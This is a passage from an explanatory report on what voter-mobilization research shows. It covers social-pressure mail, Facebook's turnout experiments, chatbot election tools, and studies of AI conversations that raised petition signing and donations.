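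The report card raised turnout by 0.7 percentage points from a base of 31.2%, with a confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.77 points. The effect was 0.7 points among people rated below average, 0.8 among those rated average and 0.4 among those rated above average. Turnout rose in 15 of the 17 states, but it fell significantly in Alaska, and the researchers could not identify why. Earlier experiments with Self letters had found gains of 1.2 to 4.8 points. The 2014 report card result is a better guide for a national campaign because it covers 17 states and does not depend on which small experiments researchers chose to publish.

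Social-pressure mail has also worked on voters the Michigan study mostly left out. In *2017 Alabama special election SMS and direct mail mobilization*, Schwam-Baird, Ferguson and Woolfalk evaluated a program aimed at 325,403 people a statistical model had identified as Black voters. One or two pieces of mail raised turnout by 1.1 points, at $54 per extra vote.

### Complaints, and a mailer in Iowa

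Many people who received the Neighbors letter in Michigan called the number on it and demanded to be taken off the mailing list, though nobody counted the calls. The Citizen's *Publicizing neighbors' voting records draws ire* (2006) quoted one resident who did not care who voted but disliked having his name on a letter to his neighbor. Green and Gerber later warned campaigns that their phones would "ring off the hook" if they used the method, and advised against it.

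In Wisconsin, the researchers counted 2,162 complaints and other messages in response to the letters, about one for every 300 households, and the sender's staff could not keep up with them. The messages the researchers could read were indignant, and press coverage was mostly critical.

Campaigns have used the technique anyway. One conservative group sent millions of Neighbors mailers before the 2012 presidential election. In 2020 liberal groups sent Michigan voters postcards telling them that local organizations might "follow up with you on your voting record." One recipient told Bridge Michigan that she took the message as a threat (*Liberal groups bury Michigan with mail shaming people to vote*, 2020).

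Senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign went further before the 2016 Iowa caucuses. It sent a mailer headed "ELECTION ALERT: VOTER VIOLATION" and "FURTHER ACTION NEEDED" that gave recipients and their neighbors poor grades for their voting (CNN, 2016). According to the Washington Examiner's *Iowa secretary of state denounces Cruz ‘voting violation’ mailer*, the grades ran from A to F, and the campaign presented the mailer as an "official public record" and warned that a follow-up notice might come after the caucuses.

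Iowa's secretary of state, Paul Pate, also a Republican, said that the mailer misrepresented both his office and the state's election law. He said there was "no such thing" as a violation for not voting often enough. Cruz told reporters that the mailing was routine and that he would not apologize for "using every tool we can," AP reported. The grades and the neighbors' records resemble methods that researchers had tested in Michigan and elsewhere, but the false suggestion that recipients had broken a rule does not, and no experiment in this literature shows that it would increase turnout. A later section considers whether such methods count as manipulation.

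### Does the anger cost votes?

*Using social pressure to drive voter turnout often backfires* (Dolan, 2013) describes an experiment in which Richard Matland and Gregg Murray tried to measure the anger directly. They gave 580 people in Lubbock County, Texas, a short description of an invented Senate candidate and a postcard with a hypothetical voting record. People who saw the postcard were more likely to be angry or afraid, and said they were less likely to support the candidate, especially if the candidate belonged to the party they leaned toward. They also said the postcard had not motivated them to vote.

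People may be poor judges of that last point. Murray and Matland also ran a field experiment in the same county in 2010, which Gerber, Huber and colleagues include in their survey of earlier work. Real letters showing people their own voting records raised turnout from 40.5% to 42.6%. The two studies used different people and materials, but together they suggest that a letter can annoy people and still get them to vote.

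The field experiments are also limited because official records show whether people voted but not whom they voted for. Suppose a candidate's letters bring out one extra supporter for every hundred people who receive them, as in Wisconsin. That gain would disappear if the letters also made one recipient in 200 switch to the opponent, because each switch changes the margin by two votes. The switches would not appear in turnout records, and a survey of 580 people would be too small to detect them.

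### Gentler letters

A sender can soften the message while still mentioning the recipient's voting record. In 2007 Gerber, Green and Larimer ran another experiment in Michigan, before local elections. J-PAL's *The Effectiveness of Encouraging Voter Participation* explains that some letters showed a recent election in which the recipient had voted, and others showed one that the recipient had missed. The flattering letter raised turnout from 23.5% to 27.6%, which was much of the effect of the embarrassing letter, but not all of it.

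In the same year, Christopher Mann tested Self letters on unmarried women in Kentucky. Turnout was 6.8% in the control group and 8.9% among women who received the letter, according to the summary by Gerber, Huber and colleagues. Adding an offer of a ride to the polls made no difference. A more helpful tone therefore did not seem to weaken the letter, although an experiment of this size could have missed a small change.

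In work published in 2011, Costas Panagopoulos found that letters thanking people for voting in the past also raised turnout. A thank-you is much less likely to anger people than a list of their neighbors. But it still reveals that the sender has looked them up, so the result does not prove that gratitude works without a sense of being watched. Both Michigan letters from 2007 likewise told recipients that the senders would note whether they voted.

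### Voting plans

Other psychological techniques don't rely on an audience. One is to ask people when and how they will vote, on the theory that a specific plan makes them more likely to follow through. David Nickerson and Todd Rogers published the best-known test in 2010, an experiment with 287,228 people during the 2008 presidential primaries. Some callers gave standard encouragement, and others asked whether the person intended to vote. A third group asked that question and also what time the person would go, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand.

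The planning call raised turnout by 4.1 points among the people reached, and the other two scripts had no significant effect. The whole gain came from homes with one eligible voter, where turnout rose by 9.1 points. Nickerson and Rogers suggested that people who live with other voters already make plans by talking to each other. This is plausible, but people in one-voter homes differ in other ways too, and the researchers could not assign anyone to a household.

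Professional phone centers reach 6% of the people they target. At that rate, the 4.1-point effect would shrink to about a quarter of a point per person targeted, no better than a cold text.

The conversation is harder to start over text. In the Alabama experiment, some texts asked people how important voting was to them, then asked those who replied to give their reasons. Only about 10% replied, so most people never got the second question. These texts did not raise turnout, alone or combined with mail. Texts with practical information may have raised it by about 0.3 percentage points, though that could be chance. A chatbot could ask as many follow-up questions as a campaign wanted, but only of people who replied to the first question.

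### Being "a voter"

An even subtler technique changes a few words. Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported in 2011 that people were more likely to vote if a survey asked how important it was to them "to be a voter" rather than "to vote." The idea was that people want to see themselves as the kind of person who votes. Turnout in the "voter" group was 14 points higher in one election and 11 points higher in another.

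There is good reason to doubt those gains, because they are larger than the 8.1 points from threatening to tell the neighbors. The samples were also tiny, with 88 people in one election and 214 in the other. When turnout is between 80% and 90%, two groups of about a hundred people can easily differ by five points by chance.

Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior*, repeated the comparison in a much larger field experiment and found almost no difference. Both versions of the survey also did less to raise turnout than a short, ordinary message encouraging people to vote. Bryan's team replied that the new experiment was run in unexciting primaries, where being a voter might mean less to people. That could matter, but most mobilization tactics work better in quiet elections. A campaign has little reason to expect much from the wording, although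 it costs nothing to try and is unlikely to annoy anyone.

### How much resentment buys how many votes

The techniques with the largest effects have generally been the ones people resent most. In Michigan, a campaign that sent the Self letter instead of the Neighbors letter would have gained about 40% fewer votes, but it would not have sent recipients' names to their neighbors. Nobody recorded how many complaints this would have prevented.

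In Wisconsin, the letters brought out around 6,300 extra voters and drew 2,162 messages to the sender, or about three extra votes per message. This ratio is a rough measure that understates how many people disliked the letters, because most people who dislike a piece of mail throw it away without writing to the sender.

More provocative messages did not always bring more votes, however. The Wisconsin group sent four versions of the letter to equal numbers of people. The version closest to the original drew 260 emails. The other three, which blamed nonvoters for Walker's election, urged recipients to call on their neighbors, or did both, each drew between 388 and 457. Turnout did not differ significantly among the four, probably because people were reacting to the chart of names more than to the text around it.

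The risk to the sender also depends on who signs the letter. Angry recipients can vote against a candidate, but they can't punish an unfamiliar group that way because it isn't on the ballot.

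## What have voting reminders on large platforms achieved?

A social platform can tell people that their friends have voted without mailing anyone's record to the neighbors, because it shows only what those friends chose to announce. Facebook tried this with almost every adult American who opened the site on November 2, 2010, the day of the midterm elections. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, describe how researchers from the University of California, San Diego, and Facebook randomly divided these users into three groups:

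- About 60.1 million people, or 98%, saw a box at the top of their News Feed that encouraged them to vote. It had a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had clicked it, and up to six profile pictures of friends who had done so.
- Another 611,044 saw the same box without the pictures.
- The remaining 613,096 saw no box.

Of the people who saw their friends' faces, 20.04% clicked "I Voted," compared with 17.96% of those who saw the plain box. Because people could click without voting, the researchers measured actual voting by matching 6.3 million users to public voting records. They used *Yahtzee*, a procedure that compares groups of people so that users remain anonymous.

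Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the box with faces than among those who saw no box. The standard error was 0.17 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.72. The estimated effect of the plain box was zero.

The faces probably helped, but the plain box may have raised turnout too. The estimate for the plain box has a standard error of 0.28 points, so its true effect could be half a point in either direction. An effect as large as that of Vote.org's texts, about a quarter of a point, would fit the data. The estimate is imprecise, even though the experiment included 61 million people, because the control group was small. Facebook left out only 1% of users, and the researchers matched about a tenth of all users to voting records, so they could check the turnout of only about 60,000 people in the control group.

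### How 60,000 votes became 340,000

Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, equal to 0.14% of the voting-age population. Only 60,000 of these came directly from people seeing it. The researchers calculated the 60,000 by multiplying the 0.39-point effect by the number of matched users who saw the faces, then dividing by 0.40, because their voting records came from 13 states with about 40% of the country's registered voters. They counted no extra votes from users they could not match, so the figure is cautious in that respect. Given the confidence interval, the direct gain could be from about 10,000 to 110,000 votes.

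The other 280,000 votes are an estimate of how far the message's influence spread between friends. The average user had 149 Facebook friends, and the researchers counted about 10 of them as close, based on how often they interacted with the user on the site. For each close friend who saw the message, a user's likelihood of voting rose by 0.224 percentage points. Other friends seeing the message made no detectable difference. Added up across all users and their close friends, the indirect effect is more than four times the direct one.

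The estimated effect on friends is much less certain. The researchers tested it by keeping the network of friendships fixed and repeatedly reshuffling who had received the message. In 95% of the reshuffles, chance alone produced a per-friend effect between −0.181 and 0.174 points. The actual estimate, 0.224 points, is only slightly above that range. A similar margin of error around it would mean between about 60,000 and 500,000 votes.

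Bond and colleagues acknowledge that their cutoff for a "close friend" was arbitrary, and the effect stood out from chance only in friendships above it. The total also assumes that each close friend adds the same amount of influence. Because 98% of users saw the faces, almost nobody had ten close friends who had all missed them. The researchers instead measured the difference when one friend missed the message and multiplied it by the number of close friends. The total is therefore too low if the first friend matters more than the tenth, and too high if people vote only after most of their friends do.

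The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. A close friend seeing the message supposedly raised a user's turnout more than half as much as the user seeing it did. That is near the top of the usual range for people who share a home, so each of ten Facebook friends would need about as much influence as a housemate. Some of them were housemates or spouses, and Bond and colleagues suspect that much of the influence passed between people face to face. Still, the 60,000 figure deserves more confidence than the 280,000 because it comes from a direct comparison of randomly assigned groups.

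### The 2012 presidential election

Facebook ran a second experiment in 2012, described in *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017). The researchers separated two features that had appeared together in 2010, the banner at the top of the page and stories further down the feed saying that a friend had voted. They assigned 96% of users to see both, 2% to see only the banner, 1% to see only the stories and 1% to see neither.

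| | 2010 midterm | 2012 presidential |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout, in points | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Effect of each close friend, in points | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Average number of close friends | about 10 | about 5 |
| Extra votes, direct | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Extra votes through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |
| Extra votes, total | 340,000 | 270,000 |

The direct effects in 2010 and 2012 are not quite comparable. In 2012 Facebook also sent phone notifications, which led some people to log in who otherwise wouldn't have. Jones and colleagues therefore included everyone they had matched to voting records, whether or not they used Facebook that day. Adjusting for this gives an effect of about 0.35 percentage points among people who logged in. The message may have worked a little less well in 2012, a presidential election, as other research would predict, but the difference from 2010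 could easily be chance. The number of votes the message directly produced rose because Facebook had more users.

The 2012 result is also fragile. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to both the banner and the stories and 73.91% among those assigned to neither, a gap that chance could explain. The gap became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, a reasonable way to reduce noise. Neither the banner nor the stories had a significant effect alone.

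The evidence that the effect spread between friends was somewhat clearer this time. The banner's per-friend effect of 0.10 points fell outside the range that covered 99% of the reshuffles, while the feed stories had no detectable effect on friends. But the effect per friend was less than half as large as in 2010, even though Jones and colleagues used a stricter definition of a close friend, which should have selected more influential people. The busier election could explain the difference, or the earlier estimate may have been too high.

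Facebook's banner was about as effective per person as an unsolicited text message, but the company could show it to tens of millions of people in a day at almost no cost.

### What platforms have published since

Platforms have published very little about the effect of their reminders since then, and no company appears to have released a comparable experiment on turnout. Most of the later figures are for registration, which is required to vote in most of the United States, but not everyone who registers goes on to vote.

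In January 2016, Facebook showed users in South Carolina a registration reminder for 24 hours. *Preliminary Results from USAGov's Voter Registration Partnership with Facebook* (2016) reported about 25,000 visitors to the government's registration page, three-quarters of whom downloaded a form or went to the state's website. It did not report how many registered.

A national Facebook reminder in September 2016 coincided with nearly 200,000 registrations and updates in California in three days, according to the California Secretary of State's *Facebook Reminder Triggers Surge in California Online Voter Registration* (2016). The Star Tribune reported that nine states publicly credited Facebook, and that online registration rose in nine others. A sudden jump in so many states is good evidence that the reminder got people to act that weekend. But some were only updating an address, and others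 would have registered before the deadline anyway, though nobody can say how many without a control group.

The same problem affects the larger totals from 2020. By September, Snapchat was reporting more than 733,000 registrations and Facebook more than 2.5 million, according to Axios' *Over 3 million U.S. voters have already registered on social media* (2020). Facebook later raised its figure to 4.4 million. The Hill's *Facebook says it's helped 4.4M people register to vote this year* explains that this was an estimate based on conversion rates (the share of people following a link who finish the task) in a few states. The estimate includes people who used Facebook's link but would otherwise have found the form themselves.

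Reach and engagement can be misleading measures of whether a registration campaign works. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three randomized trials, two of them run with advocacy organizations. The ads reached many people and got relatively high engagement, but had no detectable effect on registration among the groups they targeted. These results may not apply to platforms' own reminders, because a box at the top of the feed is harder to ignore than an ad.

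Researchers outside the companies can imitate a platform, but they can't observe real votes that way. In *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, people used a mock version of Facebook. Among the 267 who saw reminders, the number who said they had heard of an upcoming special election rose from 55 to 131. In a control group of the same size, it rose from 44 to 50. The reminders clearly informed people, though about half of those who saw them still said they had not heard of the election.

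Meta (2026), Facebook's parent company, said it would keep putting voting notifications at the top of people's feeds for the 2026 midterms. It also says state and local officials have sent more than a billion notifications through its Voting Alerts. It gives no estimate of how many people voted as a result. Outsiders also cannot check whether a platform shows its reminders equally to both parties' supporters.

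### Replaying the experiment with language models

If companies won't run or publish experiments, researchers might try to simulate them. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) recreated the 2010 experiment with about 20,000 artificial users, each simulated by a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1. The users' ages, jobs and other characteristics came from census data, and their connections came from a real Twitter network. Another model gave each user a political stance and a voting habit, such as "rarely votes."

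For 30 simulated days before the election, the artificial users looked at posts, liked or replied to some of them, and rated their likelihood of voting from 0 to 4. Some also saw a banner that began "VOTE OR BE SILENCED!" The social version of the banner added a count of likely voters and listed up to six users the viewer followed who planned to vote. On election day, each artificial user answered 1 for voting or 0 for staying home.

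When everyone saw the social message, turnout rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the plain message. Facebook also found the social message more effective, but the effect sizes differed. The direct effect of the social message was 3.9 points, ten times the real effect on Facebook. Spread between users added only 0.4 votes for each direct vote, compared with about 4.7 in the Facebook estimate.

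Shirani and Bayati point out that their users saw the message for weeks, had few distractions and never met face to face. They also note that other turnout experiments have found effects of 1 to 10 points. The experiments they cite don't make a 5.6-point effect from a banner more believable, because the larger effects came from personal visits, letters that exposed people's voting records, and the "be a voter" wording that later failed in a much larger test.

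There are further reasons not to treat the artificial users as voters. The banner appeared in the same prompt that asked how likely they were to vote, so the model could hardly overlook it. To vote, the model only had to type a 1, whereas a real voter may have to stand in line or miss work. GPT-4.1's training data also very likely included accounts of the famous Facebook experiment, so the model may have reproduced its main finding without simulating how people influence each other.

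The simulation is more useful for testing research methods. Shirani and Bayati could run the same artificial society once with everyone seeing the message and once with nobody seeing it, so they knew that the full effect in that world was 5.6 points. When only some users saw the message, the usual comparison between the two groups gave 3.9 points because it missed the effect that spread through the network. A real election happens only once, so researchers can't compare it with a version in which nobody got the message. A simulation can therefore help them choose a better experiment, but it can't show how many real people a message would bring to the polls.

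### When the platform is a chatbot

Facebook's banner showed nearly everyone the same information for a day. A chatbot can answer the question that is keeping someone from voting and, if it has a memory, raise it again later. Someone who mentions in September that she has moved could get a reminder to update her registration before the deadline. A man who works late on Tuesdays could hear about early voting and make a plan. A general-purpose chatbot is also already talking to the person, whereas a campaign's chatbot has to text strangers who may not reply.

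A chatbot can also help people get through a long ballot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Los Angeles County voter, Mia Taylor, who photographed her ballot and asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first, but directed her to voter guides when she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups.

What a chatbot usually lacks is the user's friends, whose faces seem to have made the difference on Facebook. The main companies also used few of a chatbot's other advantages before the November 2026 midterms. They mostly offered information to people who asked for it:

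- **ChatGPT** gave registration deadlines, voting locations and other requirements from the nonprofit Democracy Works, with links to official sources. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) said that this was live in the United States by October 20, and that live vote counts from the Associated Press would follow once polls closed.
- **Claude** was to display a banner linking to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service, when users asked about registration, polling places, election dates or their ballot, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).
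- **Google** was adding polling places, deadlines and results to its AI search features and its Gemini chatbot, as Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, explained. On September 9, Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) said its data would reach the Gemini app "soon." This was a change from 2024, when Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections.

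Other companies had announced less. In June, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found no mention of Meta's chatbot in the company's election plans and no updated plans from Microsoft. Perplexity's 2024 election hub was inactive, and xAI had no clear election policy.

Users did not always see what the companies intended. In tests released before ChatGPT's new voting data went live, the States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. The group collected nearly a thousand responses in six swing states, CyberScoop reported. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) cites another study, which found that nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated.

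None of the three companies announced a reminder for people who hadn't brought up the election. That probably limits the effect on turnout, because someone who asks where to vote usually already intends to. Accurate information could still help people who would otherwise have gone to a closed polling place or missed a deadline.

No chatbot company appears to have published an estimate of that effect. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned test of VoteMate, a nonpartisan AI assistant that answers questions about a voter's own ballot, but the test focuses on whether people learn enough to make informed choices. To measure the effect on turnout, a company could copy Facebook and withhold a reminder from a small random group. If about half of users would vote anyway, the company would need voting records for roughly 300,000 people in that group to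 reliably detect an effect of a quarter of a percentage point. In 2012, Facebook matched users to voting records by name, state and full date of birth, details a chatbot company may not have.

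## Can AI get people to act, and not only change their minds?

Many experiments have found that a chatbot can change people's political opinions in a short conversation. Nearly all of them end by asking participants what they now think. A campaign that wants signatures or votes also needs people to act, and plenty of people hold a view for years without acting on it.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions. It uses "persuade" for both, although getting someone to sign a petition they already agree with is mobilization.

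### Signing real petitions

The researchers recruited 14,779 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They ran one study in September 2025 and another in March 2026. Some people took part in both, so there were 17,950 responses in all.

Each participant got one of eight real petitions at random. The causes included nuclear disarmament, electoral reform, farm animals and child poverty, and the sponsors were established groups such as Save the Children and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Participants rated their support for the petition and its sponsor, then had a text conversation with an AI model such as GPT-4.1, Claude or Gemini. For about four-fifths of them, the researchers had instructed the model to get the person to sign without revealing this aim. The rest were a control group and discussed a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial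 sweeteners. Conversations averaged about five exchanges and seven minutes.

Everyone then had the chance to sign. To do so, they had to enter their first and last names and an email address, agree to receive emails from the organization, and click a button. The researchers counted only the people who completed every step.

In the September study, the signing rate was 12.8 percentage points higher among people who talked to the AI about the petition than among those who talked to it about something else. In the March study, the difference was 19.7 points. The March study used newer models, two new petitions and a new set of persuasion strategies, so it isn't clear what caused the increase. The new strategies can't account for all of it, because an instruction to supply facts about the issue appeared in both studies, and its effect rose from about 12 points to about 16.

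These effects are far larger than any in the turnout experiments, partly because of what the researchers compared. The control group spent seven minutes on an unrelated subject, so the difference includes the effects of hearing about the cause at all and of being urged to sign. No group read a leaflet making the same case or talked to a human volunteer, so we can't tell from these studies how much of the effect depends on conversation, or on AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also reviewed other petition experiments, including some on face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and found their own effects were similar or larger. But those experiments involved different causes, countries and people.

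Participants may also have signed to please the researchers who were paying them, though this is less likely when signing requires giving a real name and accepting emails than when it only requires ticking a box. Most of the causes lean left or have broad appeal, so it is unclear whether a chatbot would do as well with a petition to cut taxes or restrict immigration.

The payment also meant that nearly everyone the researchers assigned to a conversation had one, so the effect per person targeted was almost the same as the effect per person reached. A campaign can't pay voters to talk to its chatbot for seven minutes, so its effect per person targeted could be much smaller than its effect per person reached.

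### Why changing more minds did not bring more signatures

In the September study, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much a version of the AI changed support for a petition and how much it changed signing. They tested 15 versions, using five AI models with three kinds of persuasive instruction each. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Across the eight strategies in the March study, it was 0.18. If the conversations got people to sign by changing their opinion of the cause, the correlations should have been higher.

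These correlations are weak evidence by themselves because a correlation calculated from eight points is very imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for the March figure runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship could still exist.

The evidence about information is more convincing. In the September study, the versions of the AI from which participants said they had learned the most after the conversation also changed their support for the petition the most, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between learning and signing was −0.15. The correlations in the March study were almost the same, at 0.85 and −0.16.

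The instructions given to the AI also affected attitudes and signing differently. In September, telling the model to provide facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A mix of 200 other persuasive instructions raised it by only 0.07. But signing rose by similar amounts, about 12 percentage points with the facts instruction and 13 with the others. In March, the facts instruction raised signing by 16 points, compared with an average of 20 for the other strategies.

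Facts did mobilize people, and a campaign would be delighted with a 16-point increase. Facts clearly outperformed other approaches in changing opinions, but not in getting people to act.

The most likely explanation is that the conversations affected different people in different ways. The researchers separated participants who already strongly supported their petition (a rating above 5 on a seven-point scale) from everyone else. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not been strong supporters, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who had. Someone who already agrees with a petition may only need to be asked to sign it, while someone who moves from opposing it to feeling neutral still has no reason to sign, even though their opinion has changed a good deal.

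Strong supporters had little room to move up a seven-point scale, which could have produced part of this pattern artificially. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for that and concluded that it did not explain the difference. The analysis was exploratory (they had not committed to it in advance), so another team should repeat it. The finding agrees with the older distinction between persuading people and mobilizing them, and it gives a campaign a practical reason to find out who its supporters are before talking to them.

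### Eight ways of asking

The March study compared eight strategies, each with about 1,000 participants. All of them raised signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 points:

- A combined strategy, in which the AI could choose from all the others as the conversation went along, raised signing by 23.7 points.
- Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2.
- Leading people through a series of small commitments toward a pledge raised it by 20.6.
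- Facts about the issue raised it by 16.2, the smallest effect.
- The other four had effects between 16.2 and 20.6 points. They were emotional appeals, describing the person as someone who acts on their values, asking them to imagine regretting inaction, and evidence of what one individual's action can achieve.

The gap between the best and worst strategies is too large to be chance. But with 1,000 people per strategy, gaps of two or three points can easily arise by chance, so the study doesn't establish that the combined strategy is better than planning. The effects on opinion varied much more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

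The models seem to have followed their different instructions. For instance, people in the planning conversations gave high ratings on questions about planning, and people who heard emotional appeals gave high ratings on questions about emotion. So the eight conversations probably did differ, even though their results were similar.

Planning questions and identity wording had mixed results in turnout experiments when people delivered them. In these AI conversations, every technique worked, which suggests that most of the effect came from what the conversations had in common. In all of them, a participant spent several minutes discussing one cause with an AI that was trying to get a signature, and could sign as soon as the conversation ended. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly conclude that the hard part for a campaign may be getting people into the conversation, and that the choice of technique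 may matter less.

This result also makes it harder for a campaign to argue that it needs high-pressure methods. A chatbot limited to facts about the issue would still get about two-thirds of the extra signatures that the combined strategy produced.

### Asking for money

The September study included several tests involving money. Participants could donate part of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. Those who had talked to the AI about a petition gave its sponsor 8 pence more on average, or an extra 4.9% of the bonus. They could also earn money for the sponsor by clicking a button up to 100 times, at 3 pence a click. The conversation added 2.3 clicks, but that effect was no longer statistically significant without the child-poverty petition.

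At the end, participants could leave the money they had raised with the sponsor or switch it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. The conversation made them 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it. In March, when the researchers let people direct a separate 25-pence donation, the conversation made them 6.1 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsor.

The AI had the most effect on actions that required little effort or money. In September, the conversations changed petition signing and the choice of where a donation went by 11 to 13 points. People were less willing to give up their own money or keep clicking. Voting usually takes more effort than any of these, so 12.8 or 19.7 points would be a poor estimate of how a similar conversation would affect turnout.

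In these tests the AI was trying to get a signature, and any donation was a side effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that asked for money directly. The researchers gave each of 2,888 people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any of it to Save the Children. Some first chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Others first chatted with one of 18 professional canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers.

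Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

The canvassers had to type, however, which is not how they usually persuade people to donate, and typing speed matters a great deal. In related experiments on opinions, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while champion debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. They did not test this restriction with donations. But people expect political texts to be short, so a campaign's chatbot may not be able to use the AI's main advantage, which is writing long replies quickly.

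The effect on giving did not last, either. When the researchers offered the same people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. This makes it harder to apply the results to elections. Participants could sign or donate moments after the conversation, but a voter who talks to a chatbot in September may have to remember it in November. A chatbot could avoid this problem by contacting people when they have a mail ballot in front of them or when polls are open, but that would need to be tested separately.

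### What happens with voting

In experiments on chatbots and voting, some researchers check whether people voted, others ask them afterward whether they did, and others ask beforehand whether they intend to. Only the first method avoids relying on people's word, and it has produced the least evidence on chatbots.

The exception is a set of experiments with Resistbot, a service that people text to send messages to Congress. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, analyzed a 2019 test in which the chatbot reminded users to vote and told them where and when. The reminder raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. Resistbot's own unpublished experiments in 2018 had found smaller but statistically significant increases. Resistbot supplied the data and paid Mann a small fee for his analysis, but it had no right to review the article or stop him from publishing.

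An increase of 1.8 points is more than twice the average for warm texts in high-salience elections. But Resistbot's users were a favorable audience, because they had already chosen to text a political service, and many had presumably used it to contact an official. The 2019 election would also count as low-salience, which may be why the effect was larger than in 2018, a midterm year.

Mann's experiment is good evidence that people will act on a reminder from a chatbot they already use, but despite the article's title, it doesn't show that talking to the chatbot made any difference. Mann tested a reminder with polling information, which an ordinary text could also have delivered. Resistbot was an older, scripted system that could not discuss a voter's circumstances the way current models can.

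More recent experiments have used modern language models, but they have relied on what people say about their voting. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot on GPT-4o mini that used California's official 144-page voter guide to answer questions. In October 2024 they randomly gave 1,463 California voters either the chatbot or a digital version of the guide. Each person then took a quiz on one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control and criminal penalties.

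On questions whose answers were buried deep in the guide, people using the chatbot made errors 10.6% of the time, compared with 24.3% for people reading the guide themselves. Chatbot users were also about half as likely to feel very sure of a wrong answer. When people could look up whatever mattered most to their own decision, those with the chatbot spent 80% longer doing so. But on a quiz a week later, when nobody could consult either source, the two groups did equally well.

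After the election, the researchers asked participants whether they had voted. In the group with the ordinary guide, 92.6% said they had voted for president. The figure was 2.3 points lower in the chatbot group, but the confidence interval ran from about −5.8 to 1.2, so there is no good evidence of an effect in either direction. The difference in voting on the ballot measure was −0.7 points, with an interval from about −5.2 to 3.8.

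An effect on turnout would have been hard to detect in this study. Almost everyone said they had voted, which left few people to mobilize. The comparison group had a voter guide, which may itself encourage people to vote. More than a third of the original participants did not answer the post-election survey, and even without those losses the sample would have been much too small to detect an effect of a quarter of a point. Ash and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence that a chatbot can help people understand a ballot, but very little about whether it can get them to vote.

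A second team had a more encouraging result, but on a weaker measure, people's stated intention to vote. Stanford Impact Labs reports that its researchers built an AI voter guide using nonpartisan information from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, and tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. People who used the guide reported a greater intention to vote than people who used a source of their choice, though Stanford Impact Labs does not give the size of the increase. Guide users also reported less hostility toward the other party and chose candidates who matched their policy views more closely.

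Saying you intend to vote is weak evidence that you will. It takes little effort to say yes in a survey, and someone who has just spent time on their ballot may feel especially committed to using it. That feeling would have to last until the election to affect turnout. It is also hard to guess how much of the increase would remain if only some people followed through, because its size isn't given.

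Another experiment found no such increase, though it may have measured something slightly different. Macdonald (2026) describes a study by the political scientist Semra Sevi and colleagues of nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who belonged to no party. A chatbot discussed the issues each person cared about and explained where the parties stood. This improved their knowledge of those positions by about 13 percentage points, but Sevi reported "little effect on party preference or voting intention." "Voting intention" could mean whether people planned to vote or whom they planned to vote for.

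The AI in the petition studies had to get signatures, but these three chatbots were designed only to inform voters. If information is not especially good at getting people to act, it isn't surprising that teaching voters about the ballot had no clear effect on turnout. A chatbot that asked people to vote, helped them make a plan and messaged them again on Election Day might do better.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomized test of whether a modern conversational AI affects officially recorded voter turnout. Campaigns that used AI texting before the midterms could have run one.

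Academics planned at least one experiment for the midterms, a test of *VIOLETS*, a University of Maryland chatbot that answers questions about voting using official sources. The researchers planned to randomly assign residents of Montgomery County, Maryland, to use the chatbot, search for election information themselves, or answer unrelated questions. This design could show whether a chatbot does more than a search, which most earlier studies could not. But the researchers list people's "likelihood of voting" as the outcome, and their project description does not mention checking voter records. Unless they check those records, the trial will be another study of intentions or self-reports.

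### How often would the conversation happen?

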